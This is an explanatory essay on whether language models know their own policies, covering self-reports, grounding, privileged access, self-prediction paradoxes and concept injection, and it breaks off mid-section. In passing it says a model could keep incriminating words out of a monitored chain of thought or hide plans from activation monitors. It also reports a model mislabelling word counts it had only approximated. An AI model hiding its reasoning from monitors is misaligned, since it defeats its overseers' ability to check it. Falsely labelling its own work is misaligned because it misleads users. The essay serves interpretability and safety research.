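# What it would mean for a trained network to know its own policy

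## Trained networks, policies and reports about oneself

A trained neural network has a policy, a rule that turns any input into probabilities over what the network outputs next. Large language models, the networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can also generate sentences about their own policies, for example that the model likes to gamble or would refuse a certain request. Such a sentence can be wrong, or it can be right for reasons that have little to do with the model's own workings. Researchers who ask whether a network can know its own policy want to find out when these sentences are right and why.

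The nearest human counterpart is introspection, and philosophers and psychologists have never agreed on what that is. Some tie it closely to consciousness and others think it is an elaborate illusion, according to Quanta Magazine's *New Research Tests Whether AI Models Know Their Own Thoughts* (2026). The narrower question about networks is whether a model's outputs depend in the right way on what goes on inside it. Answering it doesn't require a view on whether the model has experiences, but it is still far from settled. Shiller (2026), in *LLM Introspection*, reviewed a year of experiments on whether models notice concepts that researchers plant inside them, and called the results "fairly messy".

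### From text to probabilities

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Take the string "The capital of Germany is", an example from *Lecture Notes on Statistical Physics and Neural Networks* (2026). The model turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers), passes the vectors through a stack of layers, and at the last position computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. A formula called softmax then converts the scores into probabilities, as *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) sets out:

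P(v) = exp(s(v)) / Σ exp(s(u))

Here s(v) is the score of token v, and the sum runs over every token u in the vocabulary. Suppose the vocabulary held only "Berlin", "a" and "Munich", with scores 6, 3 and 2. The exponentials are about 403, 20 and 7, so the probabilities are about 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017. A real vocabulary holds many thousands of tokens. The scores depend on the network's weights, which are numbers that training adjusts until the token that actually came next in the training text tends to get a high probability. *Words as Difference Makers* (2026) notes that GPT-3, an ancestor of the ChatGPT models, has 175 billion weights.

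A forward pass is one run of the input through the layers. The run that ended with 0.936 for "Berlin" was one forward pass, and it produced one distribution. Activations are the numbers the layers compute along the way, such as the vector at the word "is" after the twentieth layer. They change with every input, while the weights stay the same. The weights can shape a sentence about the model only through the activations computed while the model produces it, so a fact about the model must leave a trace in those activations for the model to report it.

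To produce a whole answer, software picks a token from the distribution (either the most probable one or a weighted random draw), appends it to the input and starts the next forward pass. The full output is called a rollout. Its probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each given the text before it. After "The capital of Germany is", a rollout might consist of "Berlin" and a full stop. If "Berlin" has probability 0.936 and the full stop then has probability 0.9, the rollout has probability 0.936 × 0.9, or about 0.84. The next-token probabilities therefore determine the probability of every longer output, even a whole essay.

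Many models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. In an example from OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025), a user wanted a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote in its chain of thought that exact counts were hard to ensure and that it should approximate, but it still labelled the letter's sentences "(12)" and "(18)". Notes like these are part of the rollout, so every later token can depend on them, and a person can read them. Computation within a single forward pass leaves no such text.

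In reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards, a "policy" is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. *Bottom-up Policy Optimization* (2025) applies the term to language models: the situation is the input plus the tokens so far, and the action is the next token. A model's policy is then the function from every possible input to a probability distribution over its next outputs. The model has received very few of these inputs, so nearly all of its policy has never shown up in any output.

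### A model that learns to gamble

Developers can change a policy after the main training by fine-tuning the model, which means training it further on a smaller, more targeted set of examples. Each example might offer a choice between a certain 50 dollars and an even chance of 120 dollars, and the model is trained to always choose the gamble. No example requires the model to describe itself. Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, fine-tuned an open Google model, Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, on risky choices of this kind, following an earlier experiment by Betley and colleagues.

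After enough examples, such a model picks the gamble even in lotteries that were not in its training data. A regularity like this, which holds across many inputs, is a disposition. The model's object-level behaviour is what it does when given a lottery, as opposed to anything it may output about what it would do.

Fine-tuning need not touch the original weights. Bozoukov and colleagues froze them and trained an adapter, a small set of extra weights that sits on top. They used a common type called LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. Where a layer would normally multiply its input x by a weight matrix W with d rows and k columns, the adapted layer computes

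h = (W + (α/r) BA) x

in which B has d rows and r columns, A has r rows and k columns, and α sets the strength of the change. Training adjusts only A and B, which makes r(d + k) numbers instead of dk. For a matrix of 4,000 by 4,000 and r = 1, that is 8,000 numbers in place of 16 million. Adapters suit this kind of research because they come off again. With the adapter on, the model gambles; with it off, the old policy is back, and nothing else differs between the two. The habits that researchers put in this way can be very specific. One type of model that Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, built for their experiments always chooses to buy the cheapest home.

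### The question is one more input

Bozoukov and colleagues asked the gambling model how it handles risk. Their questions included "Which do you prefer: risk or safety?" and a request for a number from 0 (completely risk-averse) to 100 (completely risk-seeking). The network processes these questions as it processed "The capital of Germany is". For the first question, software splits the text into tokens, and the same weights, including the adapter, process them and produce a distribution with some probability on "risk" and some on "safety". The reply is a self-report, meaning any output in which a model describes its own behaviour, dispositions, states or goals. The policy produces self-reports the same way it produces every other output, without a separate component that stores information about the model and answers questions about it.

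Let π be the policy, P a lottery prompt, and π(P) the distribution over the model's outputs given P. Let Q(P) be the question "What would you do if asked P?". The model's answer comes from π(Q(P)), and this self-report is true if it correctly describes π(P). The report and the behaviour it describes therefore come from the same function at two different inputs, and a function can take unrelated values at different inputs. If the report matches the behaviour, either the match is luck or something in the training or the network's workings produces it.

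In practice, a model's description of its own risk-taking can change without a matching change in its behavior. In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) added fixed vectors to the activations of four open models, a technique known as steering. They then measured how the models answered personality and risk questionnaires and how much risk they took in two betting games. Vectors built from descriptions of people with risk-taking personalities moved the questionnaire answers clearly more than random vectors did in 31 of 40 tests, but did the same for the betting in none of 40. Vectors built from the models' own bets showed roughly the reverse pattern. The models had only seven or eight billion parameters, so the exact figures may not carry over to the largest systems.

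The word "you" in a question does not guarantee that the answer will be about the model that receives it. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) trained models to answer questions of the form "Suppose you were asked P". For some of these models, the correct answers described a different model's behaviour, though the questions still said "you". A network processes "you" as a token like any other, and training strongly influences whose behaviour it refers to.

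If Q(P) simply asks what the model would output given P, the model can answer correctly by skipping the preamble and responding to P, without describing its own behavior. Binder and colleagues therefore ask for a property of the output. In one of their examples, the object-level prompt is to complete a sentence that begins "Early in 1931, the", and the model continues with "Kingdom of Nejd". The matching hypothetical question asks for the second character of the output, so the right answer is "i".

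They put the two prompts to the model in separate contexts, so neither conversation contains the other. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, take the same precaution. Their models learn to make choices on behalf of fictional characters, such as choosing between washing machines for one named Gregor Samsa. Then, in a fresh context, the models have to state how much weight Samsa gives to noise, price and so on. If both tasks were in one conversation, a model could infer the weights from its earlier choices, as any reader could.

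### Three ways to a true answer

Suppose the gambling model correctly answers "I take risks". Apart from a lucky guess, it could have reached this answer in at least three ways. In direct readout, an internal state that tilts the model towards the gamble when it faces a lottery is also active while it processes the question, and causes the answer without any lottery having run first. In self-simulation, the model runs its policy on an imagined lottery, either in its written chain of thought or within a forward pass, and describes the gamble it chooses. In self-inference, the model uses evidence that an outsider could also use, such as the gambles it picked earlier in the same conversation, or the fact that people who ask a model about its appetite for risk have often trained it to have an unusual one.

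All of these routes end in the same words, so they are easy to confuse. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) recounts a case in which a model wrote a sentence and then correctly identified its own sampling temperature, the setting that controls how random the draw of each token is. Although the model seemed to be reading its internal settings, later tests showed that its answer followed the style of the sentence and not the actual temperature, so anyone who could see the sentence had the same clues. For the lottery case, *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) holds that a model needs access to its own internals to describe its taste for risk. That may be correct, but the model's true answer alone does not establish it.

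People already ask models such questions, about their aims as well as their behaviour, and act on the answers. Kocielnik and colleagues point out that a questionnaire takes fewer resources than a full test of behaviour. OpenAI has trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to follow its answer with a "confession" about whether the answer kept to its instructions, and in the case of the 12- and 18-word sentences the confession included an admission that the counts were off. Auditors who look for unwanted habits in fine-tuned models would have a much easier job if the models could describe those habits, but Shenoy and colleagues found that Qwen3 models without special help did so less than 10 percent of the time. Ordinary users, and even journalists, ask chatbots why they did something and believe the explanation. *ChatGPT will apologize for anything*, a post on the blog AI Weirdness, criticises this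 practice and describes rebuking ChatGPT for having urged a startup to hire a giraffe as its chief executive, in an invented conversation a month earlier. A fluent answer does not show where it came from, and models now produce statements to that effect. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers interviews with the model about its own circumstances. The concern it expressed most often was whether its self-reports were valid, since it might answer positively only because of its training, though this concern is also a self-report and could itself be a product of the training.

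## What separates knowing a policy from having one

Every trained network has a policy, but having one takes no self-knowledge, just as a falling stone has a path without knowing it. To know its policy, a network must at least be able to describe it, and those descriptions must meet some standard. Without such a standard, the doubts Claude expressed about its self-reports would count as self-knowledge merely because they sound careful.

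Four conditions cover most of what people want from a network's knowledge of its own policy. The network's descriptions of its policy should be accurate, even about how it would respond to inputs it has never received. They should be grounded, meaning that the facts they describe cause them, so different facts would have led to different descriptions. They should be general, so rewording the question doesn't change the answer. And they should be available, so the network can use them when it plans or warns someone.

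### How a system can fail each condition

Accuracy on familiar prompts is cheap, because a network could have memorised the answers. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about 10^47 different prompts of ten tokens, and no network can store a separate description for each. A network that correctly reports what it would do with new prompts must therefore have something more compact than a list. Now imagine a gambling model whose reports run backwards. The stronger its taste for risk, the more cautious it calls itself, in any wording, and it plans accordingly. Its reports are grounded, general and available, but they are false. Atkinson and colleagues came across something similar in their models that choose for fictional characters. Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters chose well, yet the preferences they reported correlated negatively with their own choices. (A negative correlation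 alone doesn't show that the choices and the reports had a common cause.)

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic gives a simple example of a self-description that lacks grounding. A model may correctly describe itself as a transformer-based language model because its training included that description, without having inspected its own architecture. The same could happen with a model's description of its attitude to risk. Developers could fine-tune a gambling model on thousands of true statements about its gambling, in every phrasing, and on exercises in which it plans using those statements. If an adapter later makes the model cautious, it may still describe itself as a gambler.

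A model's knowledge of its policy is not general if it depends on how the question is worded. Suppose a model correctly answers "risk" when asked whether it prefers risk or safety, and its answer switches when an adapter changes its behaviour. But when asked for a number from 0 to 100, it always gives 50, and in French it calls itself prudent. Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) found in *Me, Myself, and π* that models that did well on one kind of question about themselves did not reliably do well on others. Stable answers can also be inaccurate. *Don't Ask* (2026), a paper on numerical self-reports, cites a finding that models' personality descriptions are stable but dissociated from their behaviour.

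The availability condition comes from philosophy. Kammerer and Frankish (2023), in *What forms could introspective systems take?*, define introspection as a process by which a system represents its own current mental states in a way that lets it use the information for "online behavioural control". Their example is a person who notices a strong temptation to overeat or start an argument and gets away from it. The person doesn't have to act on the information, but must be able to. A model would fail this condition if it correctly answered every question about its tendency to gamble but could not use those answers in its work. For instance, it might manage someone's savings with permission to pass risky decisions to a more cautious model, but never pass one on or warn the owner.

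Availability is also the condition that matters most for safety, and it can either help or harm. As Naphade and colleagues point out, a model that predicts that its next few words will break a rule can avoid writing them. It could use the same ability to keep incriminating words out of a chain of thought that people monitor.

Kammerer and Frankish exclude a scientist who learns about her own mind from brain scans, because with present technology the results would not usually help her control what she is doing. But a language model with a search tool could read its own published test results before it acts. That would be an unusual way to know a policy, but it could meet all four conditions.

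### Scoring accuracy and grounding

This example uses invented numbers to show how accuracy and grounding can differ. Models A, B and C have the same policy on three prompts. Each prompt offers a choice between a sure outcome and a gamble. One has small stakes, one has large stakes, and one has losses instead of gains. A researcher asks each model how likely it is to gamble, trains an adapter that changes the policy, and asks again.

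| | Small stakes | Large stakes | Losses | Accuracy | Grounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Policy before** | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.2 | | |
| A's report | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.93 | |
| B's report | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.93 | |
| C's report | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.80 | |
| **Policy after** | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.8 | | |
| A's report | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.93 | 0.67 |
| B's report | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.67 | 0.00 |
| C's report | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

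Accuracy here is 1 minus the average gap between report and policy. For grounding, let Δp be the change in the policy on a prompt and Δr the change in the report. The score is

G = Σ (Δr × Δp) / Σ (Δp)²

with both sums over the three prompts. For model A, the policy changes by −0.6, 0 and 0.6 and the report by −0.4, 0 and 0.4, so G = 0.48 / 0.72, or about 0.67.

Before the adapter, nobody could tell A from B. Afterwards, B repeats its old answers and still scores 0.67 for accuracy, partly because the policy on large stakes happened not to change. Model C's answers are always 0.2 too low, but they follow the change completely. A user who knew about C's error could add 0.2 to its answers, but no fixed adjustment would correct B's.

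A high G is evidence of grounding, but not proof. The adapter that changed the choices may also have changed the reports directly, without going through whatever produces the choices. This is called causal bypassing, and it can make a report true without making it depend on the fact it describes.

### A table, a weight-printing network and a comedian

Imagine a lookup table that stores an output for each prompt on a long list. For the prompt "How do you handle lotteries?" it stores "I take the gamble", which is true of its lottery rows. The builder could add rows for other phrasings, and rows in which the table hands risky decisions to someone else, until the table passed any test of accuracy, generality and availability that stayed within the list. But if the builder changed the lottery rows, the description would stay the same. Only an intervention like this reveals that the description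 doesn't depend on those rows, since the outputs looked perfect before. Suppose the builder now adds a program that reads the lottery rows and updates the description whenever they change. On a functional definition, the table and program together would then know this much about their policy, however simple the mechanism.

Another hard case is a network that describes itself in full detail. A quine is a computer program that prints its own source code, and Chang and Lipson (2018), in *Neural Network Quine*, tried to build the equivalent for weights. A network can't output all its weights at once, because a layer with A inputs and B outputs already has A × B of them. Their network instead takes the position of one weight as input and returns that weight's value. They trained it to reduce the loss

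L = Σ (f(c) − θ(c))²

where θ(c) is the weight at position c, f(c) is the network's output for that position, and the sum runs over all 20,100 trainable weights. The target moves during training, since every update changes the very numbers that the network is supposed to return. Ordinary training brought the loss down from 90.16 to 32.10. Chang and Lipson did much better when they alternated training with a step that overwrote the weights with the network's own predictions of them. That got the loss to 0.86, an error of about 0.0065 per weight. There is also a trivial perfect solution: a network whose weights are all zero outputs zero everywhere. When Chang and Lipson used the overwriting step without any training, the network quickly converged on it.

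The trained network gives a nearly complete description of itself but knows almost nothing about its policy. The weights determine what the network does with any input, but working that out from 20,100 numbers takes further computation, which this network doesn't perform. Chang and Lipson also trained a version that classified handwritten digits. It got 90.41 percent of them right, against 96.33 percent for an identical network that only classified digits, and its predictions of its own weights got worse as training went on. There is no input for asking this version which digits it mixes up. It is also doubtful that its self-description is grounded in its weights. If someone adds 1 to a single weight, many outputs will shift somewhat, but nothing makes the prediction for that weight rise by 1. Training produced the match between predictions and weights, and restoring it would take more training.

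*Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) likewise distinguishes a program that prints its own code from one that simulates what the code does. A theorem by the logician Stephen Kleene guarantees that both kinds exist. A program can contain its own full description and run it for a set number of steps, so self-simulation is not paradoxical in itself. The theorem is about what programs can do in principle, and Zhang and colleagues found no evidence that current language models have the full ability to simulate themselves.

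The philosopher Gilbert Ryle distinguished knowing how to do something from knowing that something is the case. A comedian may know how to time a joke but be unable to explain how she does it, or may explain it wrongly. By the four conditions, she has a policy for timing jokes but doesn't know what it is.

In a single training run, Atkinson and colleagues trained the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model only on choices, never on self-reports. At an early checkpoint, its choices correlated at 0.82 with the preferences it was meant to learn, but its reports correlated at only 0.25 with its choices. Like the comedian, it had a skill it couldn't describe accurately. By a later checkpoint, the correlations were 0.92 and 0.83, so its self-descriptions had improved much more than its choices. Good performance and large model size therefore don't guarantee an accurate self-description, but one can emerge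 without anyone training for it.

### f-introspection

Naphade and colleagues express knowledge of a policy as a formula. Let π(a|s) be the probability that the model outputs token a after the text s, and let f be any operation on the policy, such as "give the second word of the output". A model is f-introspective if it can, with high accuracy, directly compute

f(π(a|s), s)

"Directly" rules out a written chain of thought, in which the model could produce the output and then read the answer from it. The prompts therefore tell the model to answer immediately.

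Different choices of f give different forms of the ability. In the short-term form, f is the average value of some property g over the next K tokens:

f_short = E[g(s, next K tokens)]

where E is the average over continuations, weighted by their probabilities under π. In the earlier example about the capital of Germany, "Berlin" had probability 0.936 and "Munich" 0.017. Let K be 1, and let g be 1 if the token starts with a capital letter and 0 if not. Then f is 0.936 + 0.017 = 0.953, and a model with this ability would answer about 95 percent. The long-term form lets K grow very large, so that it covers things that only show up over long stretches, such as a persona that drifts during a conversation.

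The inverse form runs from an output back to its cause. Given an output τ, the model has to find the hidden input z that makes τ most probable:

f_inv = argmax π(τ | z, s)

where argmax picks out the z with the highest value. Suppose a reply full of "Arr" has a probability of one in a thousand if a hidden instruction asks for pirate talk, and one in a billion without it. The right answer is then the pirate instruction. This could help auditors find out whether someone had manipulated a model into a harmful reply.

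All these forms concern the policy alone. Naphade and colleagues distinguish them from mechanistic introspection, where the model computes f(θ, π(a|s), s) and θ stands for its weights. Examples include reporting which internal circuits are active and predicting how damage to certain weights would change the outputs. Policy introspection is the special case in which f does not use θ. The distinction is useful because a model could predict its answers well and still be wrong about how it arrives at them. It also allows a fair description of the weight-printing network, which comes close to mechanistic introspection for one f, the function that returns the weight at a given position, but has negligible policy introspection.

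But f-introspection is an incomplete definition of knowing a policy. It is relative to f, so a model can have it for the second word of its output and lack it for the third. Generality can only be shown by testing many different operations. The definition also has no grounding condition. If a model always replies in English, it may have memorised "English" as the answer to what language it will use, and it would still be f-introspective for that f. Naphade and colleagues try to avoid this in their experiments by using open-ended tasks on which different models give very different outputs. The ban on written reasoning also restricts how the model gets its answer, yet a model that drafts a reply, looks at it and correctly reports its second word has found out something true about its policy too.

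### Does the route matter?

Lindsey also restricts how an internal state may influence a model's description of it. He says that the model shows introspective awareness of the state if the description meets four criteria. Two are accuracy and grounding, as described above. A third, internality, requires that the state not influence the description through text the model has already produced. A model can fail this criterion by noticing, from its own strange earlier replies, that someone has jailbroken it (tricked it into dropping its safeguards).

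The remaining criterion, metacognitive representation, requires the model to register the fact about its state before putting it into words. Lindsey explains this with a thought experiment. Researchers stimulate a model so that it tends to output "love", then ask what it is thinking about. The model starts with the ordinary phrase "I am thinking about", and the stimulation makes the next word "love". The sentence is accurate and grounded, and no earlier text revealed the answer. Still, the model need not have represented anything about itself, because the stimulation towards one word was enough to complete the sentence. It is better to ask whether the model notices any unexpected thought, since stimulation towards "love" doesn't by itself produce a "yes". Lindsey concedes that his experiments offer only indirect evidence on this criterion.

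*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) adopts the same four criteria for a simpler task. Researchers alter a model's activations at one position in a text, and the model has to identify the position, or answer "none" if they altered nothing. The text is the same either way, so the model can't get the answer by reading it.

*Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (Comșa and Shanahan, 2025) proposes a much less demanding definition, under which a self-report is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism and a causal process links that state or mechanism to the report. In one of the paper's two test cases, Google's Gemini wrote a short poem about elephants and then described how it had done so. Among other things, it claimed to have read the poem aloud several times, which it could not have done. The most likely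 explanation is that the model imitated what human writers report, so its description does not meet the definition.

The other is the temperature case from the previous section. At a low temperature setting, Gemini wrote "Elephants are the largest land animals on Earth", judged the sentence plain and factual, and answered "LOW". At a high setting, it wrote a wild sentence about stampeding hordes and answered "HIGH". Comșa and Shanahan accept this as a minimal example of introspection because the temperature shaped the style, which led to the report. It fails Lindsey's internality criterion because the temperature influenced the report through the model's own output.

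Comșa and Shanahan seem right not to require that a model come to know its policy by a particular route. A woman who learns from her bank statements that she overspends does know it, even if her accountant could have told her. Internality and metacognitive representation matter instead for whether the model has found out something that outsiders could not. But the lighter definition is too weak in other ways. It requires only one correct, causally linked report, with no conditions on other wordings or on use. The causal link in the temperature case is also fragile, because a request for a wild sentence at a low setting breaks it. Grounding is a matter of degree, as the score G suggests.

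### Forecasts that defeat themselves

Even a network that met all four conditions might not be able to predict itself on every input. Rummens and Cuypers (2009), in *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability*, explain the difficulty with a choice between 0 and 1. A predictor issues a forecast P before someone takes the action A, and the forecast is correct if P = A. Suppose that the person learns the forecast and always does the opposite, so that A = not-P. A correct forecast would then have to satisfy

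P = not-P

which has no solution. This doesn't require free will. A program that outputs 1 when it receives 0, and 0 when it receives 1, is enough. Nor would more knowledge help. The predictor could know exactly how the program works, and know that its own forecast is about to fail, and it still could not issue a correct one.

A language model can predict its own action and then act with that prediction in its context. It may gamble after writing "I will play safe" and play safe after writing "I will gamble". *On the computational capabilities of physical systems part II* proves more generally that no physical computer is predictable to itself, because it can't give the opposite of its prediction as its prediction. This rules out a total self-predictor, a system whose forecasts about itself are right for every input, including inputs that contain the forecast.

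The trouble arises only if the system sees the forecast before it acts. *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013) describes a forecaster who puts her prediction in a sealed envelope, to be opened after it has come true. Experiments that ask a model for a forecast in one conversation and test its behaviour in a separate one also keep the forecast out of the model's input when it acts. In the notation of the previous section, a report about π(P), where P is now a lottery prompt, can be correct even if the model would do the opposite when someone adds the report to the prompt, because the prompt with the report added is a different input.

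Rummens and Cuypers also consider a system that always does what it is forecast to do. Then P = P, so any forecast comes true. This case is more insidious for anyone testing a model, because a model that has just written that it would refuse a request may refuse it to stay consistent. The report would then be correct only because it caused the refusal.

A forecast stated as a probability sometimes avoids the paradox. Let h(p) be the model's probability of gambling after it has received the forecast p. If h has no jumps, there is always some p with h(p) = p, and that forecast is correct. For example, a contrary model with h(p) = 1 − p gambles half the time when the forecast is 0.5. If h has a jump, every forecast can be wrong, as happens with a model that always gambles when the forecast is below 0.5 and never gambles otherwise. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015)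 uses the same idea for an imaginary device that answers questions about programs, which can also consult the device. A program might ask whether its own probability of outputting 1 is more than one half, and then do the opposite. The device can answer at random without contradiction, and the program then outputs 1 half the time. According to *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016), no actual program can be such a device, but a program can approach one through successive guesses.

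The limit also doesn't rule out prediction in general. In the 1960s the philosopher Michael Scriven argued that a person who works out a forecast and defies it is unpredictable in principle. Lewis and Richardson, in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*, replied that he had assumed that predictor and person can both finish their calculations, even though each has to calculate what the other will do. They granted that for any predictor there is someone it can't predict, but not that any one person can defeat every predictor. A model that can't forecast its own contrary replies may therefore still be predictable to a model with more computation, and it can still be right about itself whenever it doesn't receive the forecast, or receives it and takes the gamble anyway.

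## Privileged access to one's own internal states

You can tell that you are hungry without watching yourself, but other people have to go by your face, your words or a medical test. Philosophers call this asymmetry privileged access. If a language model had something like it, we would learn more about the model's policy by asking it than by asking an equally capable model that had read the same transcripts of its behavior.

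"Privileged access" can refer to an advantage or a mechanism, and the two are easy to confuse. From here on, it means only the advantage. A model has privileged access when it can learn about itself by a method more reliable than any available to a matched outsider, which is another model or observer with the same evidence and at least as much training and computation. The mechanism is direct readout, in which the state that causes the behaviour also causes the report.

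A model can have privileged access without reading out an internal state, or the reverse. If it answers a question about lotteries by simulating itself, it may answer more accurately than any outsider, because no outsider has exactly the same policy to run, yet it hasn't read out a state. If it processes a glowing film review and reports that its internal representation of sentiment is positive, that representation may have caused the report, but anyone with the review could have guessed the same thing.

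### Alston's list and Armstrong's scanner

In "Varieties of Privileged Access" (1971), the philosopher William Alston distinguished the many advantages that people had meant by the phrase. Someone might be infallible about her own mind, so that she never believes she is in pain when she isn't. She might be omniscient about it, so that none of her mental states escapes her. Or her beliefs about it might be incorrigible, meaning nobody else could show them to be wrong. These advantages are independent, so a person could overlook half her feelings and still never be mistaken about the ones she noticed. Researchers who study language models claim nothing this strong for them. They look for an advantage that is comparative and comes in degrees, and in most of their experiments the models fail more often than they succeed.

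David Armstrong's *A Materialist Theory of the Mind* (1968) argues that introspection is an inner sense, in which one part of the brain scans another much as the eyes scan a room. Such a scanner could misfire, and a neurologist with better equipment might know more about the brain than its owner does. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) groups inner sense with other theories that say a mind knows its states by forming representations of them. On rival theories, people work out their own minds much as they work out other people's, or they answer "Do I believe it will rain?" simply by considering whether it will rain. A language model could use these other methods too, but Singh and colleagues think that claims about "introspective awareness" in models invite the reading that something inside the model inspects its states.

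### Three definitions for language models

Binder and colleagues define introspection as access to facts about oneself that do not follow, logically or inductively, from one's training data. Song, Lederman and colleagues, in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, count a process as introspection if it gives information about internal states more reliably than any process a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less. *In-Context Neurofeedback* calls a model's privileged access to a quantity "strict" if the model can reliably recover the quantity because its internal states encode it, but an observer with only the model's input and output texts can't.

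The definitions give different verdicts on simple cases:

| Case | Binder and colleagues | Song and colleagues | Strict version |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model concludes from its own odd replies that someone has jailbroken it | Yes | No | No |
| In a fresh conversation, a model trained on gambles calls itself a gambler | Doubtful | Yes, if no equally cheap method does as well | Depends on how many tests the observer may run |
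| A model correctly names a concept that a researcher planted in its activations | Yes | Yes, if it beats guesswork | Yes |

Jack Lindsey, in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, finds the definition by Binder and colleagues too weak because it covers the jailbroken model, which has learned nothing that a reader of the conversation couldn't learn. The definition may also exclude too much. The gambling model's training data consist of gambles, so anyone who read them could infer that the model will gamble. The model's true report that it will gamble would then not count, even if it came from direct readout.

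On the strict version, no fact about a policy is private, because an observer who may try enough inputs can recover any part of the policy from text alone. Singh and colleagues make a similar point about an experiment in which Plunkett and colleagues trained models to weigh price, noise and other attributes in a certain way. The models could report how they weighed these attributes, which gave them an advantage over an observer who saw a single conversation, but perhaps none over one who could sample their choices.

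Comparing how much computation the model and an outside observer need avoids this problem. To measure a model's taste for risk, an observer might have to run a hundred lotteries, which takes at least a hundred forward passes. A model that gives an equally reliable answer in one or two passes has an advantage in Song and colleagues' sense. It would lose that advantage if the observer could do just as well with a quick guess, such as assuming that people who ask about risk have usually trained the model to gamble. Their definition therefore suits knowledge of a policy best, although it needs a rule about what the observer may look at. The definition excludes third parties with special knowledge of the situation, such as a researcher who has just planted a concept. Someone who reads the activations with a simple classifier is a harder case, because that takes far less computation than a forward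 pass.

### A program that prints "my activations were altered"

Singh and colleagues agree that introspection needs privileged access but don't think that is enough. Every computation in a language model works on activations, so a report can depend on hidden activations without being about them. They therefore also require second-order computation. A first-order representation is about the task, such as the sentiment of a review, while a second-order representation is about another representation and has content like "my normal state has changed".

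Their main example is a rule that a programmer could write in one line. Suppose that adding a vector to a model's activations increases their norm, which is the length of the activation vector (the square root of the sum of its squared entries). The rule is

if ‖h‖ > t, print "my activations were altered"

where h is the activation vector at some layer and t is a threshold. With a suitable t, this rule could detect interventions reliably. Its reports would be accurate and grounded, and a reader of the text couldn't match them. Singh and colleagues still see no monitoring in it, only a cause with an effect, like a metal strip that bends when it gets warm. They compare real monitoring to reflection in programming languages. An ordinary program uses the values in its memory, while a reflective program can also obtain descriptions of those values and act on them.

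A functionalist, who holds that a state's causes and effects make it the kind of state it is, can reply that the rule falls short only because it does so little. A programmer could improve it to catch interventions that leave the norm unchanged and to ignore unusual text that raises the norm without any intervention. Its output could also make the model hedge its answers or ask for a check. After enough improvements like these, it is hard to say what a genuine monitor would have that the program lacks. Singh and colleagues suggest looking for similar evidence. They say the detector should generalise across relevant abnormalities, later processing should use its output as information about the model, and it should track the intervention itself and not just a cue such as the norm.

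They could answer that two mechanisms may produce identical reports and still differ inside. This matters in practice because mechanisms that have agreed in every test so far may disagree in the next one. But the functionalist can accept this, since a difference in internal organisation is a difference in causes and effects. The one-line rule also fails the generality and availability conditions from the previous section. The second-order condition is probably more useful as a source of further tests than as a fifth condition for knowing a policy.

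### Labels taken from a model's own activations

To test whether models can report their own activations, Li Ji-An and colleagues used a method named after neurofeedback, in which people learn to change their brain activity by watching a live reading of it. They ran a model on first-person sentences from an ethics dataset, about things like telling a crying baby that one loves or hates her, and trained a simple classifier on the activations to separate moral violations from the rest. The classifier defines a direction in activation space. The researchers scored each sentence along that direction and split the scores into two groups, labelled 0 and 1. They then gave the model many labelled sentences and asked it to label new ones. It did considerably better than chance, which they took as a sign that models can monitor their activations.

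The activations, however, are computed from the text, so the model may simply have worked out from the text that one label went with bad behaviour. To test this, Singh and colleagues shuffled the moral labels before training the classifier, which still produced a definite direction in the activations, but one with no moral meaning. On this direction, Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters did little better than always guessing the more common label. Ji-An and colleagues had also used the directions along which the activations vary most, which don't depend on moral labels. For these, Singh and colleagues trained a classifier on the word vectors before any layer of the network had processed them, and it was at least as accurate as the model's own answers.

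They found the same weakness in an experiment by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues on conflicting beliefs, in which a prompt might contain evidence that the capital of France is Rome. The researchers measured how strongly "Paris" and "Rome" showed up in the activations, sorted the results into three levels, and asked the model to predict the level from examples. Gemma-3-27B predicted the level for the true answer correctly 48 percent of the time. A classifier that received only the vectors for "France" and "Rome" from the prompt reached 57 percent. Results like this show that the models could have succeeded without access to their activations, though not that they lack it.

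Ji-An and colleagues also asked models to change their activations by producing a sentence that imitated one of the labels. A model can do that by writing something obviously kind. *In-Context Neurofeedback* prevents this by making the model repeat one fixed sentence for 50 turns. After each turn the model gets a score computed from its activations, and it must raise the score without knowing what it measures. In some conversations the score rewarded, for example, positive sentiment, in others it rewarded negative sentiment, and in others it was random. In the sentiment example, the activations drifted towards positive in all three conditions. The predicted difference between opposite rewards was statistically significant in 45 of 120 comparisons, but always small (under half a standard deviation for the activations). A model that could do this well might hide its plans from researchers who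 monitor its activations, so the weak result is mildly reassuring, though it covers only four models with at most 70 billion parameters.

### Planting a concept

Concept injection changes a model's activations without changing the text, so the model can't identify the injected concept from the text. Lindsey first made a vector for each of 50 words. For "bread", he gave the model the prompt "Tell me about bread", recorded the activations just before the reply, and subtracted the average for other words. This leaves a vector v that roughly represents bread. Adding a large enough multiple of v during an ordinary conversation makes a model bring up bread.

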